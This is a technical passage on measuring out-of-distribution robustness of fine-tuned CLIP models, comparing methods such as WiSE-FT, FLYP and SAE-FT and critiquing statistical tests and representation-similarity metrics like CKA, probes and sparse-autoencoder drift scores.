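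Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning, and none worked. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. One method, replaying ImageNet images, kept ImageNet accuracy at 63%, but the model retained no more effective robustness.

They also looked at which images the models got right. 4.8% of ImageNet's test images were misclassified by every reference model. At its peak effective robustness, the best model classified 10% of those images correctly. Ordinary models mostly misclassify the same images, which helps to explain why their accuracies fall along a line. Effectively robust models seem to misclassify different ones.

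### Models with different training data

A line fitted to ImageNet models suits other ImageNet models, but ImageNet isn't strictly ID for CLIP. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show that the choice of ID test set can determine which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr images, and used ImageNet-V2 as the OOD set. When ImageNet was the ID test, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' line and looked more robust, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the ID test set was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked better under the other's ID test because it scored low on that test.

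Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, x and y:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b).

The reference models now define a plane instead of a line. In a parallel test with models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the mean error in predicting CIFAR-10.2 accuracy fell from 2.2 points to 1.0. The ImageNet models' apparent effective robustness on CIFAR-10.2 fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. CLIP's advantage on the ImageNet shifts also shrank, so some of the effective robustness that earlier papers credited to CLIP came from the choice of ID test.

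Fitting the plane requires many reference models (148 in the CIFAR experiment) and a test set for each source of training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can draw such a test set from the private data used to train the original CLIP. Shi and colleagues also leave out ImageNet-A because of its odd behaviour. When every method adapts the same CLIP checkpoint to ImageNet, one line can reasonably serve as the baseline for all the fine-tuned models, but comparing their effective robustness with that of the zero-shot model is much less reliable.

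### A worked comparison from 2026

In March 2026, Chopra and colleagues published results for each test set for CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column is the mean of the results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-A-Plus, a set derived from ImageNet-A. They call these two sets natural adversarial data. TPGM is a fine-tuning method that limits how far the weights can move from their pretrained values.

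| Method | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | Sketch | R | Mean of V2, Sketch and R | Mean of A and A-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | 62.6 | 52.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 39.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 49.6 | 71.4 | 64.7 | 50.9 |
| TPGM | 82.9 | 73.5 | 50.2 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 50.9 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 50.0 |

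WiSE-FT has the highest mean accuracy on the three shifts. It beats full fine-tuning by 6.2 points, the zero-shot model by 4.0, FLYP by 1.9 and TPGM by 1.1. The 4.0-point margin over the zero-shot model is also its relative robustness. A paper could truthfully report any of these four margins as the gain from weight averaging.

The means also combine quite different results:

| WiSE-FT's margin over | V2 | Sketch | R | Mean of the three | Mean of A and A-Plus |
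|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +2.5 | +6.5 | +9.5 | +6.2 | +10.6 |
| Zero-shot | +11.2 | +3.3 | −2.5 | +4.0 | −2.5 |
| FLYP | +0.1 | +2.0 | +3.7 | +1.9 | −0.9 |
| TPGM | −0.4 | +1.4 | +2.3 | +1.1 | −0.9 |

Nearly all of WiSE-FT's gain over the zero-shot model comes from ImageNet-V2, the set most like the adaptation data. On ImageNet-R and the natural adversarial sets, the zero-shot model is still 2.5 points better. WiSE-FT's margin over FLYP comes instead from the two sets of renditions, the only sets where it leads. The two methods tie on ImageNet-V2.

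The margin between FLYP and WiSE-FT depends on the content of the test sets. FLYP averages 0.2 points more than WiSE-FT on the photographs of ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, but WiSE-FT averages 2.9 points more on the renditions. The table therefore gives a reason to prefer WiSE-FT to FLYP for drawings but not for unusual photographs, a difference that the overall mean obscures.

Andreassen and colleagues give the numbers for their ImageNet-V2 line (w = 0.9225, b = −0.4896), so effective robustness on that set is easy to calculate.

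| Method | Predicted V2 accuracy (%) | Actual (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.5 | 61.9 | +6.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 70.4 | 70.6 | +0.2 |
| FLYP | 72.1 | 73.0 | +0.9 |
| TPGM | 72.4 | 73.5 | +1.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.9 | 73.1 | +1.2 |

The least accurate model has by far the highest effective robustness, though Shi and colleagues' argument applies to it in full. WiSE-FT's margin over full fine-tuning is 2.5 points, of which 1.5 are predicted by its higher ID accuracy and 1.0 is effective robustness. That 1.0 point is modest, since ordinary ImageNet models in Taori and colleagues' results scatter around the ImageNet-V2 line by about as much. A Wide ResNet-101 lies 0.9 points below the line, and the older GoogLeNet lies 1.0 above it. The differences between WiSE-FT, TPGM and FLYP are far smaller than this scatter.

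The same paper's results for the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32 are quite different. WiSE-FT leads full fine-tuning by only 0.1 points and trails FLYP by 0.2 on the three shifts, but it leads FLYP by 2.2 on the natural adversarial sets. The averaging coefficient, a, probably explains part of the reversal. Chopra and colleagues report that the WiSE-FT model's weights lie at a relative distance of 0.08 from the pretrained ones, compared with 0.38 for full fine-tuning. WiSE-FT's weights lie on the straight line between the pretrained and fully fine-tuned weights, so if both figures refer to the same fine-tuning run, a was only about 0.2.

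With a coefficient that low, ID accuracy is only 70.2%, compared with 74.9% for full fine-tuning. On ImageNet-V2, this WiSE-FT model is 2.7 points less accurate than the fine-tuned model, but its effective robustness is higher, at +3.6 points compared with +1.1. This result is a real example of the conflict between models A and B.

### Sampling error

Chopra and colleagues give no error bars for these accuracies, but part of the uncertainty follows from the size of the test sets. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

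√(p(1 − p) / n).

A model at 48% on ImageNet-A's 7,500 images has a standard error of 0.58 points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.1 points either way. WiSE-FT's scores in the table have standard errors of 0.44 points on ImageNet-V2, 0.25 on ImageNet-R and 0.22 on ImageNet-Sketch. The mean of those three has a standard error of 0.19 points, because errors on separate sets partly cancel. WiSE-FT's lead of 1.9 points over FLYP is therefore much too large to come from the choice of test images.

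Smaller test sets give much wider intervals. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that a network with ordinary training scores 88.5% on CIFAR-10.1, with an interval from 86.8% to 90.4%, and 82.2% on CIFAR-10.2, with an interval from 80.6% to 83.8%. A one-point lead on either set would be weak evidence by itself.

The formula underestimates the error when images resemble each other. Many Camelyon17 images come from the same slide, and ImageNet-Sketch contains flipped and rotated copies. Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by building a test set from a few images and many altered versions of each, which made OOD accuracy vary much more between models. When images come in groups, such as slides or camera locations, the experimenter should estimate the error by resampling whole groups.

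### Paired tests

Two models tested on the same images share much of their sampling error, because an easy batch of images helps both. A paired test uses this by counting only the images on which one model is right and the other wrong. If the first model alone is right on b images and the second alone on c, the margin is (b − c)/n. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

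and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance.

In the ViT-B/16 table's source, FLYP scores 48.1% on ImageNet-A and WiSE-FT 47.6%. The difference of 0.5 points is about 38 images. Whether it could be chance depends on how often the models disagree, which the published averages don't reveal. Two invented cases show the range:

| Only FLYP correct | Only WiSE-FT correct | z | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
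|---|---|---|---|
| 150 images | 112 images | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 400 images | 362 images | 1.4 | 0.17 |

The margin is the same in both cases, but it is statistically significant only in the first. Papers could settle such questions by releasing each model's prediction for every image, a small file compared with the model itself.

Pairing helps most when the models are similar, as two fine-tuned versions of one checkpoint usually are. It helps less when one model is zero-shot. Andreassen and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP is right unusually often on images that more accurate models get wrong, so b and c, the counts of images that only one of the two models gets right, are both large.

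For a mean over several test sets, the experimenter can use a paired bootstrap, which draws images at random with replacement within each set, recomputes both models' means on the same draw, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the differences between the means gives the interval. For effective robustness, the fitted line is also uncertain, and Taori and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples to put a confidence band around theirs.

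### Training runs

A paired test compares two trained models, not two methods. If FLYP beats WiSE-FT on ImageNet-A with z = 2.3, another random seed might still reverse the result. To make a claim about the methods, a team has to train each one several times. If both have a standard deviation of s between runs and each has k runs, the standard error of the difference between their means is

s · √(2/k).

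With a standard deviation of s = 0.5 points and three runs of each method, the standard error of the margin is 0.41 points. Even a margin of 0.9 is uncertain, because so few runs give an unreliable estimate of s. Under a standard t-test, which allows for this, a margin of 0.9 becomes significant at the 5% level with about four runs of each method, and a margin of 0.2 with about 50.

Sharing runs between methods can reduce the compute needed. WiSE-FT starts from a fully fine-tuned model, so a team can measure the difference in accuracy between each averaged model and the fine-tuned model it came from. The spread of these differences is often smaller than the spread of the accuracies. A team can compare two penalties in the same way if both use the same data order and starting head.

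Repeating only the fine-tuning does not capture variation between pretraining runs. That variation accounted for most of the spread in OOD accuracy in Yang and Park's artificial world, and Teney and colleagues saw clear differences between pretraining seeds on Camelyon17. Few teams can repeat the pretraining of CLIP, so error bars on CLIP results usually show how a method varies on a single checkpoint.

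### Published margins of less than a point

Many published leads fall between 0.2 and 0.9 points. For example, SAE-FT's 0.2-point lead over WiSE-FT at a = 0.5 is averaged over four ImageNet sets. A single model's mean over those sets has a standard error of about 0.2 points from sampling alone. If the two models disagreed on 10% of the images, a paired comparison would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.13 points, and a 0.2-point lead could still be due to chance. Variation between runs adds more error, so such a result is best described as a tie.

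WiSE-FT scores 0.9 points below FLYP on the natural adversarial sets, and this gap is harder to dismiss. ImageNet-A-Plus derives from ImageNet-A, so it adds little independent evidence, and the two sets together are equivalent to roughly 7,500 independent images. If the models disagree on 10% of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.37 points, so this FLYP model is probably better than this WiSE-FT model on such images.

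That doesn't make FLYP the better method for them. The table appears to rest on one run of each method, and changing the averaging coefficient alone could close the gap. In the ViT-B/16 sweep by Wortsman and colleagues, lowering this coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4 raised ImageNet-A accuracy by 1.6 points.

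## Testing whether a better representation explains the margin

A margin larger than the sampling error and the variation between runs shows that one method did better than another, but not why. Many papers attribute the margin to better internal features, claiming that the new method kept what the model had learned in pretraining or built features that also suit the shifted data. As evidence, they usually compare activations before and after fine-tuning, but this comparison can look convincing even when the features don't explain the margin.

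### Three ways to compare features

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced CKA, or centered kernel alignment. The experimenter runs the same images through two networks and stores the features as matrices X and Y, with one row per image. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if images that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. It is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

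The formula is simpler when both networks have the same uncorrelated features but with different variances, aᵢ and bᵢ:

CKA = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²).

High-variance features dominate the CKA score. Suppose one feature has a variance of 100 and nine others have a variance of 4 each. Deleting the nine small ones still leaves a CKA of 0.993 with the original representation, although they account for about a quarter of the variance and may contain all the information that separates two of the classes.

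The second tool is the linear probe. Its accuracy shows whether a simple head can extract information such as an object's class or position from frozen features.

The third tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Morelli and colleagues trained one on the final image vectors of the zero-shot model. For an image vector r, it computes

s = TopK(W_e r) and r̃ = W_d s,

where s lists the activations of the dictionary features and r̃ is the reconstruction of r. In CLIP ViT-B/16, r has 512 numbers and the dictionary has 2,048 features, of which TopK keeps the 16 most active. Two scores then describe a fine-tuned model. Feature overlap is the average share of an image's active features that stay active after fine-tuning. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

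FVU = Σ‖r − r̃‖² / Σ‖r − r̄‖²,

where r̄ is the average image vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value above 1 means that the autoencoder does worse than always predicting the average.

### SAE-FT and its plain control

SAE-FT uses the same autoencoder during fine-tuning. If Δr and Δs are the changes in an image's vector and in its feature activations since fine-tuning began, the loss is

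L = L_CE + λ [ λ₁‖Δr − W_dΔs‖² + λ₂ (1/p) Σₖ (1 − mₖ)|sₖ| ].

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, p is the size of the dictionary, and mₖ is 1 if feature k was active for this image before fine-tuning and 0 otherwise. The first penalty keeps the change within what the dictionary can express. The second discourages new features. Since exactly 16 features are active at a time, each new one displaces an old one, so this penalty also preserves the old ones. The model adapts by changing their strengths.

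The plain L2 penalty replaces everything in the square brackets with ‖Δr‖². As Morelli and colleagues acknowledge, this already recovers most of the robustness. It comes within 0.1 points of SAE-FT on both ImageNet and the four OOD sets. Two other controls did about as well. An L1 penalty, which sums absolute changes instead of squared ones, averaged 64.3% on the OOD sets, and a penalty based on 16 principal components averaged 64.5%.

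SAE-FT also leads WiSE-FT by 0.2 points in OOD accuracy on the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and on SigLIP2, a newer image-text model. The paper reports no results with the plain penalty for these two models, so the control covers only ViT-B/16.

The drift measurements use ImageNet test images. The table sets them beside the accuracies for ViT-B/16.

| Model | CKA with zero-shot | FVU | Feature overlap | ImageNet (%) | OOD average (%) |
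|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Plain penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9 | 64.6 |

The accuracies for full fine-tuning and WiSE-FT come from earlier papers, so they may have been measured on slightly different weights from those used to compute the drift scores.

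There are several reasons not to accept yet that keeping more of the pretrained features gives a method higher OOD accuracy, although the table seems to support this explanation from the second row down.

### When the metric repeats the training objective

SAE-FT has the highest overlap of the four fine-tuned models, but its loss directly penalises low overlap, so the score shows that the optimisation worked, not that the preserved features improved accuracy. The same applies to the plain penalty's CKA, since a model whose image vectors hardly move will have a CKA near 1.

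Feature-task alignment, another metric in the paper, is also partly circular. It averages the cosine similarity between each active feature's direction and the vector of the correct class, giving more weight to stronger features. The score rises from 0.058 for the zero-shot model to 0.071 with the plain penalty and 0.086 with SAE-FT. Training a classifier pulls image vectors towards their class vectors, so some increase is likely with any method. The gap between the two penalties is more interesting, but their ImageNet accuracies differ by only 0.1 points.

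*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports an extreme case in which language models trained to have dissimilar features reached a low CKA. However, the gradients of their prediction loss stayed as similar as before, and their outputs hardly differed.

A reader can detect this problem by comparing the metric's formula with each method's loss. If lowering one of these losses improves the metric by construction, the paper needs a second metric that no method in the comparison optimised.

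Feature overlap also needs a noise baseline. With the plain penalty, CKA and FVU barely move, yet a third of the active features change. Morelli and colleagues interpret this as the model adapting which features it uses, but TopK has a sharp cut-off, so a tiny change can replace the 16th most active feature with the 17th. Adding random noise of the same size as Δr to the zero-shot vectors would show how much overlap is lost without any meaningful adaptation.

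FVU has a related weakness because it depends on the old dictionary's directions. If fine-tuning only rotated the image vectors, CKA would stay at 1 and a new probe would do as well as before, but FVU could rise sharply. An FVU of 1.28 therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning destroyed information. Training a new autoencoder on the fine-tuned vectors would show whether they still have a sparse description. But even a good reconstruction is weak evidence of useful features. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders with the lower reconstruction error were far worse at detecting machine-written text.

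### Similarity to the pretrained model is not accuracy

The first two rows of the table have nearly the same OOD accuracy, 59.5% and 59.1%, even though their CKAs are 1.00 and 0.40. A linear probe leaves the encoder untouched, so its CKA is exactly 1, but Kumar and colleagues' probe on the same kind of CLIP model averaged only 58% on these four OOD sets. The plain penalty averages 64.5% with a CKA that also rounds to 1.00. The difference must come from the head, from changes in the features too small to noticeably change CKA, or from both.

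WiSE-FT keeps only 43% of the active features, yet its OOD accuracy is within 0.2 points of the two penalties'. Keeping the final features almost fixed is therefore one way to reach about 64.5% OOD accuracy, but not the only one.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked systematically whether similarity scores track OOD accuracy. In each set of 100 models, they took the one with the highest OOD accuracy as the reference. They measured how far every other model's features were from the reference's features on ID data, and whether the more distant models had lower OOD accuracy. Besides CKA, they used the Procrustes distance, which is the squared distance that remains after rotating one set of features onto the other. The table gives rank correlations, averaged over layers, where 1 would mean that ranking the models from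 nearest to farthest also ranks them from highest to lowest OOD accuracy.

| Models differ in | OOD test | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | HANS | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Training seed (ResNet-14) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.04 | 0.06 |

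Both measures gave some information about OOD accuracy on HANS, where it ranged from 0% to nearly 60%, but little or none on the other tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that OOD accuracy varied less on those tests, which makes any link harder to find. These models differed only in their random seeds, so the results don't rule out a stronger link across different fine-tuning methods. A paper that relies on such a link should show it by plotting the metric against OOD accuracy for many runs, including the untouched model and the linear probe.

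Even a representation similar to that of a model known to generalise may not give good OOD accuracy. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained student networks to fit the features of a teacher with good OOD accuracy, but the students still failed to generalise. They attribute this to networks learning features unrelated to the label alongside the predictive ones, which causes errors when the data shifts. In Yang and Park's experiments, copying a good model's activations helped, but only partly.

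### How CKA changes without behaviour, and behaviour without CKA

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) started from a CIFAR-10 network with 85.9% accuracy. They trained it further to keep its outputs while moving the CKA scores between its layers towards chosen targets. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all layers similar, 85.4% when they made them dissimilar, and 85.5% when they arranged the scores into a picture of a Christmas tree.

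The main mechanism is simple. Suppose that a share ρ of the images, at most half, stay where they are, and all the others move together in one direction. As the distance grows, CKA with the original features approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · (‖m‖² / mean ‖x‖²) · √D,

where m is the average feature vector of the images that stayed, x stands for the feature vector of any image, and D is the effective number of dimensions. With ρ = 0.1, a ratio of 0.3 between the squared lengths and D = 9, CKA falls to 0.1. A linear head need not notice if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement.

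Davari and colleagues confirmed this on real features by moving one class away from the others without crossing any class boundary. CKA fell towards zero, while a single linear classifier still labelled over 90% of examples correctly in both versions. Moving one image out of 10,000 had a similar effect at larger distances. They note that such shifts may never occur in many applications, and they advise using CKA cautiously rather than abandoning it. Fine-tuning a classifier tends to push the classes apart, so some of the fall to 0.40 in the SAE-FT table may be equally harmless.

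Rescaling features can also lower the CKA score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs two networks whose next layers give identical outputs, although their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which approaches zero as M grows. The formula for uncorrelated features gives the same value when two features have variances M and 1 in one network and 1 and M in the other. At M = 10, the CKA is 0.20.

CKA can also stay high after real damage to the features. This reverse error is more dangerous for a claim that a method preserved them. Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of a BERT model's last layer, starting with the smallest. CKA showed a larger change than the one between two random seeds only after 97% of the components were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance exceeded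 its own difference between seeds after about 85% of the components were deleted, when the probe still scored 70%. In the ten-feature example above, the Procrustes distance is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, while CKA is only 0.007 below its maximum.

A small sample also inflates CKA. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard score tends towards 1 as the number of features grows relative to the number of samples, even for unrelated random data. This bias hardly matters with 512 features and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, but it may affect the robotics study by Ruiz and colleagues. They computed CKA separately for each simulated scene, using at most 44 to 104 frames depending on the suite. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists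 the bias as a known problem with CKA.

Some inexpensive checks catch most of these errors:

- Recompute CKA without the images that have the longest feature vectors, and again after giving every feature the same variance. A large change means that a few images or features determine the score.
- Shuffle the rows of one matrix so that its images no longer match those of the other. Any similarity that remains is bias, and the debiased version of CKA should remove it.
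- Report the Procrustes distance next to CKA.
- Delete the small principal components of the pretrained features and retrain a head. If accuracy falls while CKA stays near 1, a high CKA in the main experiment doesn't show that the method kept what matters.

### Information that the deployed head does not use

Probes measure something closer to accuracy, but the result depends on the probe's training data. A probe trained on labelled OOD images shows that the information is present in the features, but the deployed head never had those labels and may not use that information. In the robotics study, such probes recovered much of the position information from a model that had already lost most of its OOD success. Mukhoti and colleagues used probes to measure forgetting for this reason. They wanted to know what the encoder still recognised even if the original head no longer fitted it, whereas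 an OOD margin depends on the head as well as the encoder.

Reporting the deployed head's accuracy beside the accuracies of two probes of the same features makes it possible to detect the difference. In these invented figures, which are OOD accuracies in percent, a new method beats its baseline by 5 points.

| Model | Deployed head | New head trained on ID data | New head trained on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
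| Baseline | 55 | 56 | 70 |
| New method, if its features are better | 60 | 61 | 75 |
| New method, if only its head is better | 60 | 56 | 70 |

In the last row, the margin disappears when both methods' heads are retrained in the same way, so the features can't be the cause. The labelled OOD images for the third column have to be separate from the test images.

Probing a pretrained model can also give an early but unreliable hint of how well it will generalise after fine-tuning. Yang and Park probed their 278 artificial-world models before adaptation. The top tenth by probe score contained 7 of the 15 models that later generalised well, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but the other 8 fell outside it.

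The choice of layer can change the conclusion too. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) trained probes at every layer with a few labelled OOD samples. Across six datasets, the best layer generally beat the last one. Some of that lead may come from choosing the best of many layers by OOD accuracy, but two methods could still rank differently when compared with last-layer probes than with probes at earlier layers.

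Drift also varies by layer. Ruiz and colleagues compared a robot model's features for each task just after it learned the task with its features for the same task at the end of training. In the vision encoder, CKA differed by at most 0.02 between ordinary and altered scenes, and the gap was largest in the part that produces the movements. Measuring only the vision encoder would have shown almost no sign of the OOD problem.

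SAE-FT's drift scores cover only the final image vectors of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether earlier layers changed or how far the features of sketches moved. Repeating the measurements on unlabelled OOD images would take little work. A claim about the model's predictions should be based on the layer whose output the head receives, and a paper that searches other layers should report the full search.

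### Ablate, match the drift and intervene

Testing a causal claim requires an experiment that changes the supposed cause and holds other things fixed. The simplest is the ablation that Morelli and colleagues ran, which gave evidence against the dictionary being the source of the OOD gain on the ImageNet shifts. The results were similar when they classified four other datasets with the fine-tuned image encoder and CLIP's original text encoder. The plain penalty and SAE-FT both averaged 87.8%, compared with 86.7% for the zero-shot model and 83.1% for full fine-tuning. The dictionary brought a sizeable gain only on iWildCam.

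Ablation can also provide evidence that the new ingredient explains the margin. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers trained on autoencoder features had higher OOD accuracy than those trained on the original embeddings. Without the sparsity penalty, the results were similar to those from the original embeddings. This control keeps the autoencoder and its extra training on ImageNet, so it suggests that sparsity caused the gain.

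SAE-FT's results also depend on the dictionary. With 8 or 32 active features instead of 16, or with a dictionary half or twice the size, its OOD average falls to between 60.7% and 62.4%, well below that of the plain penalty. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalty strengths for these runs, and they note that the number of active features changes the penalty's effective strength. The accuracy may have fallen simply because the model drifted further.

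For this reason, an ablation should also match the amount of drift. Two penalties can differ in which changes they allow and in how much change they allow, and only the first difference is evidence for a special ingredient. A suitable measure of the amount is

drift = mean ‖r − r⁰‖² / mean ‖r⁰ − r̄⁰‖²,

where r⁰ is an image's vector before fine-tuning and r̄⁰ is the average of these vectors. Unlike CKA, it doesn't stay near 1 for every well-regularised model.

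1. Train the new method and the plain penalty at several strengths each.
2. Measure the drift of every model on held-out ID images and on unlabelled OOD images.
3. Plot OOD accuracy against drift for both methods, and compare them where drift and ID accuracy are both equal.

If the two curves coincide, the new method is only another way of limiting drift. If the new method's curve is higher, the direction of the changes matters. In that case, running SAE-FT with random directions instead of the learned dictionary, again at equal drift, would test whether the directions need to be meaningful.

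The published results allow half of this comparison. Raising SAE-FT's overall strength λ from 50 to 90 lowers its ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raises its OOD average from 64.3% to 64.7%. At λ = 75, it matches the plain penalty's ImageNet accuracy of 82.8% and has an OOD average of 64.7%, compared with 64.5% for the plain penalty. Matching ID accuracy therefore increases the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 points, which a single run can still produce by chance. The paper reports neither a similar sweep for the plain penalty nor how far the vectors moved.

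The most direct test is to change a trained model's features and see whether its accuracy changes too. Morelli and colleagues describe a photograph of a pirate ship that zero-shot CLIP labels as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the "pirate ship" feature is stronger than the "schooner" feature, and the model labels the photograph correctly. This describes the change well, but the correction might also come from the other features, the part of the vector that the dictionary doesn't capture, or the new head.

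An intervention could separate these causes. The experimenter restores the old activations of chosen features and leaves the rest of the vector as it is:

r′ = r + W_d(s′ − s),

where s′ equals s except at the restored features. If the label returns to "schooner", those features were necessary for the correction. The test needs a control in which other features change by the same total amount, and it should cover all the images that the two models label differently, including OOD images.

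*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports a simple intervention of this kind. The experimenters fine-tuned a Qwen model on mathematical reasoning and found the autoencoder features at layer 25 that had shifted most. They set these features to zero a few at a time and measured accuracy on a mathematics test. They concluded that fine-tuning mainly affects a small group of features tied to particular abilities. Zeroing can push activations outside the range that occurs in normal use, so restoring the values from before fine-tuning is a gentler test. Yang and Park's experiment with true and shuffled city coordinates went further by supplying the correct representation and using a wrong one of the same form as the control.

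Experimenters can also exchange whole parts of a network. In model stitching, a small trained layer connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, and the accuracy of the combination shows whether the second network can use the first one's features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the result is easier to interpret than a CKA value. For two fine-tuned versions of one CLIP model, the experimenter can leave out the connecting layer and swap the heads directly. If the baseline's encoder with the new method's head recovers most of the OOD margin, better features were not the main cause of the margin.
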